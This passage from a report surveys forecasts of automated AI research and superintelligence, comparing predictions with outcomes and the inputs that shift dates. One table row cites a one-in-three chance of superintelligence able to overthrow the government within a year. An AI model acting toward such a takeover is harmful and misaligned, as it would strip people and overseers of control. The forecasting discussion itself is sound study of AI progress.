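| Cotra, 6 November | Superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute grows at its old rate |
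| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Scarce chips limit the gains from coding much more than those from taste |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | Implicitly, scarce chips do not stop automated research from fitting years of progress into one |
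| Christiano, in Patel's interview, 16 November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Development continues on its current path |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Small changes in acceleration could move the date a lot |
| Erdil, in Patel's debate, 27 November | Explosion that takes AI beyond any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | In his earlier work, thought and experiments are each less useful without the other |
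| Kokotajlo, in the same debate | The same event | More than 50% before 2029 | As in the AI Futures model |

Some of these forecasts differ less than they appear to. Mowshowitz and Lifland's group disagree only about whether a SAR in 2027 is more or less than 50% likely. Erdil could also be right about 2029 even if a SAR arrives before then, as long as its work does not lead to an explosion.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

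In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify was about 65% as fast as its AI 2027 scenario had predicted (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Later data raised this to about 75%, and by August the group's range was 70–90%. At the 65% pace, an event that AI 2027 placed 20 months after its publication would come after about 31 months. The takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

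The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to software research was much further behind the forecast than most other measures, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

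Based on METR's report, Lifland and colleagues now calculate that AI's effect on the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario, which reverses the earlier grade. Some of that change may come from better measurement rather than faster progress, since the earlier grade relied on the forecasters' own estimates of how much AI was helping.

Naam compares the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. He calculates that AI 2027 implied tasks more than 110 times as long as those AI could complete in real work at OpenAI or Google. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on METR's benchmark tasks was slightly ahead of a central version of their 2025 model. The scenario may therefore have been right about benchmarks but far too optimistic about research work, at least at those two companies.

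Forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. People with excellent records in forecasting world events underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. This record gives more support to forecasts that AI will soon master tasks with clear answers than to forecasts that it will soon transform the whole economy.

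The AI Futures Project has also changed its dates in both directions. In December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old one had. In one comparison, where the delay was five years, about two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for software gains getting harder to find, and a bug had inflated its estimates of early speed-ups. Adding experiment compute to the model accounted for only about one year of the delay. Slower growth in companies' compute and staff added about another year, and revised estimates made up the rest.

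Outside the group, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also moved its forecasts towards later dates. Its author thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough well above the trend.

The group then moved its dates earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New models had continued a faster trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although all three used the same forecasting model (Lifland,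 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

These revisions show that the group responds to evidence, but its forecast dates can move by years within months. The December correction reduced the modelled effect of early automation. METR's findings now suggest that the effect was larger than in the corrected model.

### What moves the dates most

For the first milestones, the most important input is how much AI already helps. The August update includes a simple calculation for an Automated Coder that makes this easy to see. It takes today's coding uplift, subtracts one to get the gain over working without AI, and assumes that this gain keeps doubling at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at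 a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | April 2030 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, as adjusted staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

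Changing only the estimate of today's uplift, within its plausible range, moves the date by more than two and a half years. METR's report changed forecasts so much because it suggested that the uplift was near or above the top of that range.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift is so large. He had earlier explained METR's finding by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast, but he now thinks the implications of that assumption are absurd. Under his assumptions, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. The 98% follows if making everyone seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times the staff. By the same method, if OpenAI's researchers would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier models, AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But they were comparing frontier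 models with GPT-5.2, so their answers understate the gain over working without AI. METR also studied Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

If AI's uplift is small, something else must explain the acceleration, and Tadepalli again points to experiment compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute relative to its usual trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any help from AI. Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI's help had already given Anthropic a decisive advantage, but it is weak evidence because Google's internal models may still be worse.

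Substitution seems to have a smaller effect on the date of an Automated Coder, since adding experiment compute to the group's model delayed that date by one year. It matters much more once AI does most of the research, because labour can then grow by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

The returns to research mostly affect how long it takes to get from a SAR to superintelligence, so two forecasters could agree on a SAR in 2027 and still differ by years on when superintelligence will arrive. Davidson reads METR's report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that it will set off an explosion. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

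Turning research into broad capability takes further time. In August, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training runs needed to apply software improvements, which made the takeoffs in its model somewhat slower. It does not model data shortages separately, though Lifland lengthens his own forecasts partly to allow for them. Tadepalli notes that many people with long timelines expect progress to slow after a SAR, because AI will need data from fields outside AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its report does not cover how long it would take to reach broad capability. In the view of those with long timelines, that could take years after a SAR, even if the AI Futures Project's date for the SAR is right.

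The forecasts also differ in how much they depend on METR's partly redacted report. Cotra's extrapolation depends on it almost entirely, and Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest influence on their update. Patel also has an argument from mathematics that doesn't depend on the report. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have moved their dates months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. Clark's and Redwood Research's forecasts came before the report, so neither depends on it.

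If Anthropic's acceleration is 1.3-fold, METR's lower figure, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI's contribution is about 1.2-fold, the same speed-up that Lifland and colleagues assume for May. That would remove most of the case for a SAR as early as February 2027, but it would not affect Clark's estimate of 60% by the end of 2028.
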